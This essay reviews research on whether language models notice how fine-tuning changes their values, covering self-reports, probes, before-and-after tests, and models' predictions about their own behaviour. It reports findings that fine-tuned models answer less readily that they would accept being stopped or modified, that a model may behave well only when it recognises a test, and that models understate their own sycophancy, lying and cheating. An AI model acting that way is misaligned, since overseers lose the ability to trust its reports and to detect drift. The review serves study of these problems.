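The probes might be wrong, but they passed a reasonable check. The researchers pushed a model's activations along a probe's direction by different amounts, and an AI judge correctly identified which of two replies came from the higher setting in 63% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the state.

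Asking the model to rate itself also changed what the researchers wanted to measure. Probe scores after the rating question differed from those after the user's ordinary next message by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the last reply had just as large an effect. The self-ratings tracked probe scores from after the question much more closely than those from before it, so they partly reflect a state that the question produced. Vaugrante and colleagues also used numerical ratings, but averaged them with other kinds of answers.

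Models can also fail to predict how their answers will change. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) reports tests of ten models that accept both images and text. In one of the four tasks, a model received either the plot summary or the poster of a film, named the film's genres, and predicted which genres it would name if it had both. The researchers then supplied the missing item. The models changed their answers for a median of 70.1% of films, but the median share of changes they predicted was no higher than 9.6% on any task. Answers changed more often than predicted in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, and no answers changed in the other two.

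This looks like an end-of-history illusion, but Ellenberg's objection to the 2013 surveys applies here too. Even if the poster was likely to add some genre, a model's present list could be its best single guess. The prompt also encouraged that guess by describing it as normal to repeat the present answer if the missing item would add nothing. When the researchers removed this remark for two of the models, the median share of predicted changes on the film task rose from 10.3% to 32.0%.

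Javadov and colleagues also asked the models whether their input was sufficient, which largely avoids the problem because a model can answer "insufficient" without predicting what its new answer will be. The models seldom gave this answer when their answers later changed, so they do seem to overrate the information they have. But the study changed only the information given to the models. A model that can't predict how a film poster will affect its answer might still be able to report that fine-tuning has made it less cautious.

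### Comparing behavior before and after

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues against asking models about drift at all, because the weights that may have changed also produce the self-description. This goes too far as an objection to every self-report, since the self-ratings that Vaugrante and colleagues collected did change with training. It is more convincing as a reason not to rely on a model's account of how much it has changed. Kaplan instead proposes asking a model the same questions before and after a change and comparing the answers.

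The test includes 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether a model would turn down resources or influence that its task doesn't need, and 30 about whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each question comes in six wordings. The test also includes 35 harmful requests. An AI classifier labels each answer as aligned (broadly, safe and cooperative) or not.

Kaplan tried the test on two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, after fine-tuning them on 6,000 answers to medical questions. Kaplan set the share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice, and compared each model with one fine-tuned only on correct advice to separate the effect of the harmful advice from that of fine-tuning itself.

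Every model answered every question twice. On self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points, even though nothing had changed between them. Kaplan also calculated the smallest change that the test would detect four times out of five. On self-interest, this was about 3 points for Qwen when it reasoned before answering, and 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen without reasoning.

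Qwen can write out its reasoning before it answers, and an operator can switch this off. The table shows how far the share of aligned answers about self-interest moved, in percentage points, compared with the model trained on correct advice:

| Share of harmful advice in training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen without reasoning | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

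A company that tested the 75% model only with reasoning switched on would have found no change. If it later switched reasoning off to save money, the same model would have given aligned answers 30 percentage points less often than the comparison model. Qwen doesn't seem to have been hiding bad intentions, because its written reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning, or that reasoning restores the effect of its original safety training.

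This also makes it harder to say what an accurate self-report would be. With reasoning on, the 75% model could correctly report that the harmful advice had hardly changed its answers about self-interest, but the same report would be false with reasoning off.

Kaplan also tested whether harmful examples could shift Qwen without retraining. Adding 100 harmful medical exchanges to its context, written as if Qwen had given the answers, moved its self-interest score by less than one point. Geng and colleagues found that text in the context could cause shifts, but they used different material and models. Kaplan ran this test only with reasoning on, which had hidden most of the effect of retraining.

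A before-and-after test can also miss changes that its questions don't cover. In a preliminary run covering seven tendencies, Kaplan found no detectable change in the overall score, although aligned answers about self-interest had fallen by about 18 points. None of the questions measured Schwartz's ten values, so a model could start ranking security above benevolence without affecting the results.

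Measuring activations directly might catch some of what the questions miss, but it can show that a model was retrained without showing whether its behavior got worse. Fine-tuning on correct advice did not make Qwen's behavior less aligned, but it shifted the model's internal measure of power-seeking about twice as much as the harmful content then added. Some of the signal that Yoshida and colleagues' probe detected may also reflect retraining rather than worse behavior.

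A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Two AI judges rated how likely Kaplan's questions were to come from a test rather than a real user, and the average rating was 6 out of 7. Answers to the self-interest questions that looked most like tests drifted no less than answers to the others, which is somewhat reassuring about accidental change. But if a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, both sets of answers could look equally good however much its ordinary behavior had changed. Kaplan suggests drawing questions unpredictably from real use, but did not test whether that would solve the problem.

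## Would a model trained on human writing inherit the human blind spot?

Language models learn to write mainly from text by people, and people often give inaccurate accounts of how they have changed. If a retrained model wrongly claims that it has always behaved as it does now, it may have picked up the habit from that text. The case for this explanation can be reconstructed in four steps:

1. When people write about their own lives, they misjudge how much their values have changed.
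2. A model that learns to predict such writing learns to produce accounts with the same misjudgments.
3. When the model describes itself, it relies on what it learned from those accounts.
4. The model will therefore misjudge changes in its own values much as people do.

Wang and Koch (2026) make a related but narrower claim in *Beyond Sycophancy*. They tested how eight models revise moral judgments and concluded that the patterns "appear inherited rather than rational". They mean that models, like people, cling to views described as their own and give way to united opposition. They didn't ask the models whether their views had changed.

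### What would a model copy?

People make different errors about how they have changed. In studies, voters overlooked changes in their politics, while students on a study skills course remembered an improvement that hadn't happened. Which error a model picked up would depend on what people write about, and how often.

People don't write about a random sample of their changes, either. They are more likely to write a memoir about losing their faith or leaving a political party than about holding the same opinions for thirty years. If stories of conversion and recovery outweigh remarks like "I've always loved the sea", a model that imitates them would overstate its past change. It might also predict little future change, since the life stories that Dan McAdams hears tend to end in vague futures where little happens. The model would then show the same gap between past and future as the people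 in the 2013 surveys, but its error about the past would be the opposite of Marta's. This is conjecture about what training text contains, which researchers could check by counting phrases such as "I used to believe" and "I have always believed" in a public collection of training text.

A model could also copy a mistaken human claim without copying the mistake. Suppose Marta writes online that she has always been careful. Her post leaves out the true rating of 4 that she would have given security at 28. A model that learns to write such sentences learns to claim that it hasn't changed. That claim is false if fine-tuning moved the model's rating of security from 4 to 6, but true if the rating stayed at 4. Imitation would give the model a standard answer about how much it has changed, which might be too low, too high or correct.

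Michael Ross's account of memory leads to the same conclusion. If a fine-tuned model keeps no usable trace of its earlier behavior, it has only a theory of how much it has changed, so

perceived change = assumed change

whatever the actual change was. Human writing could supply the assumption, but so could other parts of the model's training.

### Three other explanations

Developers may train models to present a constant character. They want a chatbot to behave the same way with every user, and people who grade its replies may prefer steady, confident answers about itself. A model could then learn to deny change because denials scored better. This is plausible but needs direct evidence. The undetected switches among Wu's annotators aren't evidence for it, because they would make the training signal noisier without favouring denials of change.

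A model may also base its description of itself on text about AI assistants, such as news reports, technical papers, fiction and saved chatbot conversations. It would then describe itself much as it would describe any other chatbot.

The simplest explanation for a fine-tuned model's failure to notice that its values have changed is that it can't consult its earlier weights. This limit would apply equally to a system trained on no human writing, so it isn't inherited from human psychology.

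These explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Models with pretraining only | Questions about itself and about other AI systems | Models shown their own earlier and later answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human self-description | Narrators in their text already show the human pattern | Answers differ as people's answers about themselves and others do | May explain the difference away, as people sometimes do |
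| Training for a constant character | No special tendency to deny change | Denies change in itself more than in others | Plays down the difference |
| Text about AI assistants | Depends on how much of this text they learned from | Similar answers for both | Do no better than another model given the same answers |
| No access to earlier weights | Stated change doesn't follow actual change | No advantage in judging its own change | Improve sharply |

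Several of these explanations could be true at once. Lack of access would explain why the changes a model reports don't track its actual ones, but it doesn't predict what the model will say instead. That answer could come from human writing, post-training (everything developers do to a model after pretraining) or text about AI. Access may also be partial, since Yoshida and colleagues trained probes that detected some signs of a shift in the models' activations.

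### Do models cling to their own views as people do?

The argument from human writing works only if models pick up people's habits as well as their vocabulary. The most striking evidence is in *Kernels of Selfhood*, in which Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tried the essay experiment from cognitive dissonance research on GPT-4o. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a neutral one about the normal distribution. The researchers then told it that an unrelated task was starting, asked it to ignore the essay and give its true view, and had it rate Putin on four questions.

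In the larger of two studies, they collected 150 responses under each of six conditions. In half the conditions, they told GPT-4o that it could freely choose which essay to write, but that one kind would be more useful to them. In the rest, they simply told it what to write. The table shows how far its ratings moved compared with the neutral essay, in standard deviations:

| Essay | Told what to write | Told it could choose |
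|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +2.0 | +2.7 |
| Against Putin | −1.4 | −1.8 |

Better essays don't seem to explain why the shifts were larger with a choice. Claude 3.5 rated all 600 essays about Putin for quality and positivity, and controlling for these ratings barely changed the result.

Comparing these shifts with the much smaller ones in human experiments is misleading, because both are measured in standard deviations. Repeated answers from one model probably vary less than answers from 150 different people, and when the spread is smaller, the same difference equals more standard deviations.

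It is also unclear whether people show the effect of choice, since Vaidis and colleagues did not detect it in their replication across 39 laboratories. GPT-4o therefore behaved more like the people described in psychology textbooks than like most people in the largest test so far. It may have learned the textbook account, although critics dispute the replication's result.

The critical commentary *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* reports that a positive or negative essay shifts GPT-4o's ratings no matter who wrote it, and that seemingly irrelevant prompt details can have extreme effects. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues claim that new data invalidate this criticism, and stress that they never took the effect as a sign of sentience.

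The two sides agree on more than the titles suggest, since Lehr and colleagues had already accepted that the essay's tone might carry over into later text. Their evidence for something more is the effect of offering GPT-4o a choice. A finding about who wrote the essay doesn't explain that effect, but the prompts offering a choice also used different words, any of which might have mattered. The researchers also didn't ask GPT-4o whether its view had changed, so the study can't show whether it would have noticed.

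Kumaran and colleagues tested attachment to one's own answers more directly. They mostly tested Gemma 3 12B, which answered questions about the latitude of cities, received advice from a supposed second model, and then answered again. It changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible, compared with 32.5% when it was hidden. Seeing the first answer also raised the model's confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although it gave the model no new information. When the first answer was attributed to another model, the difference in how often Gemma changed its answer disappeared.

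Two further tests ruled out simple explanations. The first tested whether the model relied more on the words in its context than on knowledge stored in its weights. It used invented cities whose latitudes were all in the context, and the effect was much the same. The model changed its answer 17.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden. The second tested whether the model copied the visible answer without reconsidering the question. The researchers asked which of two numbers was even and replaced the model's correct answer with the wrong one. The model dropped the planted answer 74.5% of the time, but changed its own answers only 8.8% of the time.

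People tend to give extra weight to information that supports what they already believe, but Gemma did the opposite when its first answer was hidden. Advice against that answer moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as probability theory would justify, while supportive advice moved it only 1.1 times as far. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may make models too deferential. If so, post-training can override a tendency that must appear often in human writing.

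Wang and Koch looked at moral views, which are closer to values than latitudes are. They recorded each model's answers to 78 dilemmas on a seven-point scale. Then, in a new conversation, they told it that it had previously given an answer it hadn't favoured. Unlike the models in Wu's experiment, these had no accurate record to look up. The researchers counted the false answer as adopted if the model now gave it a higher probability than its original favourite. They also tried presenting the same answer as the user's or as another AI's:

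| Model | Described as its own answer | Described as the user's | Described as another AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 61% |

These models accepted a false history far more readily than most of Wu's models accepted a false statement about an answer still in the conversation. Much of the effect came from the word "your". On a smaller set of dilemmas, GPT-4o adopted 80.6% of false answers introduced with "Note that your previous answer was", but 13.3% when the researchers left out "your".

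When given an argument for their original view, the models also kept between 26% and 47% of their adopted answers, except Qwen-2.5, which kept 86%.

Newer models were much harder to mislead. The five that Wang and Koch class as newer adopted answers presented as their own 12% to 42% of the time. These rates differed by 5 to 27 percentage points from the rates for answers attributed to another AI. Developers presumably trained these models on human writing too, so human writing alone can't explain why the older models were easier to mislead. Wang and Koch connect the lower adoption rates with efforts to make models less sycophantic, but the newer models also tend to be more capable, so the cause is uncertain.

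The three studies show that models can resemble people in how they treat their own views. None of them compared a model before and after post-training, so they can't show where the resemblance came from.

### Where a model learns to speak as an AI

Published training text and intermediate models make it easier to test the claim that a model describes itself by the same means as people do. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) gave the same forty prompts to two small model families at 66 points during pretraining. Šekrst repeated the prompts after each published stage of post-training for one of them, OLMo 2, which has about a billion weights.

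The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs about 0.28 times per billion tokens in a close stand-in for OLMo 2's pretraining text, and about 2,700 times per billion tokens in the sample conversations that the model learned to imitate in the next stage, supervised fine-tuning.

The model's own text changed accordingly, with the share of continuations written in the first person as an AI rising from 1.8% at the end of pretraining to 31.1% after supervised fine-tuning. Over all of pretraining, about three-quarters of such statements came from prompts to continue a story about a chatbot. According to Šekrst, pretraining taught the model to depict machines that talk about themselves, and fine-tuning made it write as one by default.

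The next stage trained the model to prefer some replies to others. This hardly changed how often the model spoke as an AI, but among replies to a direct question, it reduced the share that claimed consciousness from 25.2% to 12.4%. Developers can therefore change what a model claims about itself without checking whether the claims are true. That makes training for a constant character more plausible, though Šekrst studied claims about consciousness, not about changed values.

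The resulting character varied widely with the prompt. The finished model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies to a plain question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when instructed to ignore its guidelines. When Šekrst removed the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak, the share of continuations in which the model spoke as an AI fell from 33.8% to 5.2%.

When asked to write a diary entry as itself, the finished model also still described a human day in 24 of 25 entries, with river walks and jogs through a park. If such a diary said that its writer had grown more cautious with age, the model could easily have taken that claim from human life stories. But the claim would describe an imaginary person, and the model would have no such past to get wrong.

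So whether a model describes itself as people do seems to depend on the prompt. It answers a direct question as the assistant its developers trained, but it may write like a human narrator when invited to write freely about its life. Larger commercial models have had much more post-training than OLMo 2 and might not write human-like diaries at all.

### Are a model's self-descriptions about that model?

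In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) provide the broadest evidence that models describe AI assistants in general. They tested twelve versions of nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. Nine evaluations measured the models' actual behavior. They covered general knowledge, demographic bias, sycophancy, cheating for a higher score, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. Two had the model act as an airline's customer-service agent with users who wanted it to break company rules, and one tested for serious misconduct such as blackmail.

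Each evaluation covered several situations. The sycophancy test, for example, covered 23 exam subjects, and the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure in each one. They then asked the model to predict its rate in each situation and correlated the predictions with the measured rates. A model that gave the same prediction for every situation scored 0.

| Information given | Model asked about itself | Model asked about capable AI agents in general | Another source of predictions |
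|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (other models' answers about themselves) |
| The model's measured rates in other situations | 0.19 | Not tested | 0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record) |
| Exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (other models' answers about themselves) |

When the models were given only a description, their predictions about themselves were almost useless. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, predicted that it would never give in to pressure in any subject. Seeing the exact questions improved the models' predictions, but it helped about as much when the researchers asked about AI agents in general. The difference between the two results, 0.24 and 0.28, was too small to be reliable.

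The 0.35 in the last row overstates how well another model's answers fit the tested model's behavior. The researchers averaged the other models' answers, which cancels some of the individual errors. A fairer comparison uses each model's own answers, which had a correlation of 0.27 with that model's behavior and 0.25 with the other models' behavior.

The models showed no special self-knowledge when given their own records. They predicted their own behavior no better from those records than from another model's. Claude Sonnet 4 also made better use of the records than they did, but this is weaker evidence because it may be better at this kind of prediction than the smaller models.

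Some evaluations gave little opportunity to test self-knowledge. Models mostly agree on which exam subjects are hard, so only about 4% of the reliable variation in general knowledge was specific to a particular model. In the tests with the airline agent, that share was up to about 97%, so poor predictions there are stronger evidence of poor self-knowledge. However, the models saw only the opening of those long conversations, which would make prediction hard for anyone.

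After allowing for how the other models behaved, a model's predictions from the exact questions still correlated weakly with its own behavior (about 0.12). That might reflect some self-knowledge, or the predictions might just capture more about the questions than the other models' average behavior does. The largest models' direct reports were not reliably more accurate than the smaller models', though the estimates were too uncertain to rule out a modest improvement.

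Despite the apparent conflict, these results could be consistent with those of Vaugrante and colleagues, whose models rated themselves as more harmful after harmful training. A correlation across situations doesn't measure a model's overall level of harmful behavior. A model's self-ratings might correctly rise after harmful training without tracking which situations bring out the harm. Blandfort and Pawar also compared overall levels and found that models understated their harmful behavior. Predictions from a description were about 19 percentage points too low on average. A model with that bias could still correctly report that it had become more harmful.

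### A favourable bias and an outdated self-description

The models did predict better results for themselves than for AI agents in general. On six evaluations where a high rate meant harmful behavior, Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves when given a description, and 9 points lower when given the exact questions. On general knowledge, where a high rate is good, models predicted higher rates for themselves. The researchers added this comparison after examining the final test results, so it deserves less confidence than the analyses they planned in advance.

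The bias resembles the human tendency to think well of oneself, which Anne Wilson and Michael Ross used to explain why people criticize their former selves, so models may have inherited it from human writing. But a company that trains a chatbot to refuse harmful requests would also be likely to teach it that it doesn't do harmful things. Both explanations fit the gap. Including models with only pretraining might have helped distinguish them, but the study had none. The bias also concerns present behavior. In reports about change, it might lead a model to deny having become worse or to exaggerate how much it has improved.

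Blandfort and Pawar favour the explanation that the weak predictions come from text about AI assistants, which would give every model a similar picture of how such systems behave. They also point out that ordinary training doesn't reward a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. The models' similar answers about themselves and about AI in general fit well with reliance on such text. But these answers don't rule out that models lack access to their own tendencies, since a model without that access would also rely on general knowledge.

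The researchers also tried to train self-knowledge into four models, using records of how often each had answered "yes" to different kinds of question. The models became better at predicting how readily they would agree to statements, but the training also changed that behavior. The table compares the trained models' predictions with measurements from before and after training, on kinds of question they hadn't trained on:

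| Model | Correlation with its behavior before training | Correlation with its behavior after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.71 | 0.72 |

Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a trained model partly describes the model it used to be. Qwen fits this best, because its predictions matched its earlier behavior more closely than its new behavior. They name Llama as the main example, but its published figures show the opposite pattern. The comparison covers only 40 categories of question, so small differences in the figures mean little.

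When this happens, the model resembles the version of Marta who has an outdated picture of herself and so perceives too little change. The cause is easy to identify in the model: its training examples described its behavior before training, and the training then changed that behavior. This explains the error without any need for human life stories.

The models also learned only a narrow skill. In a separate test, the researchers trained models to predict features of their next answer to a single prompt, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its reports about its general tendencies hardly improved. Predicting a model's next answer is evidently different from accurately describing its usual behavior, and a model would need to do the latter to detect a change in its values.

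### A proposed experiment

Researchers could test whether a model's answers about its own change come from human writing by varying the writing it is trained on. They would start with several copies of an open model that has had only pretraining, and continue training each copy on a different collection of text. The first collection would contain life stories that stress change, and the second would contain life stories that stress constancy. The third would contain accounts of AI assistants that change greatly between versions, and the fourth would contain accounts of assistants that stay the same. The fifth, for comparison, would avoid both subjects. All the copies would then go through the same post-training, except that half would also learn to present a constant character.

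Next, the researchers would fine-tune versions of each copy to rate security differently, for example at 3, 5 or 7 on a scale from 1 to 7, and then fine-tune them all to rate it 5. No version could then tell from its present rating alone how much that rating had changed. The researchers would ask each version how much its rating had changed and how much it expected the rating to change in future. They would ask the same questions about another AI system, then repeat them all with the version's earlier answers in view. Versions could answer in their own words, including "I can't tell", and people who didn't know the versions' history would score the answers.

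Ross's account suggests a way to analyse the results. For each copy, the researchers would fit

stated change = *a* + *b* × actual change

where *b* shows how closely a model's answers follow what happened to it. The model's assumed change is *a* ÷ (1 − *b*), provided *b* is less than 1. Suppose versions that changed by −2, 0 and +2 report changes of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Then *b* is 0.25 and *a* is 1, so the model assumes a rise of about 1.3 and gives its actual change a quarter of the weight.

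If models can't consult their earlier weights, *b* should be close to 0 until the researchers supply the old answers. If models imitate human self-description, the assumed change should be larger after life stories that stress change than after those that stress constancy. If the assumed change followed accounts of AI assistants instead, that text would matter more than human self-description. If post-training is responsible, the assumed change should depend mainly on whether the model learned to present a constant character, and versions with that training should deny change in themselves more than in other AI systems.

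The researchers would have to measure each version's ratings several times, to allow for noise and to check that the added text hadn't by itself changed how the model rates security. They should also ask the models to write about fictional people. If those characters don't report more change after the model has trained on stories of change, the added text was too weak to test the argument, and similar answers about the model itself wouldn't be evidence for or against its having inherited the blind spot.
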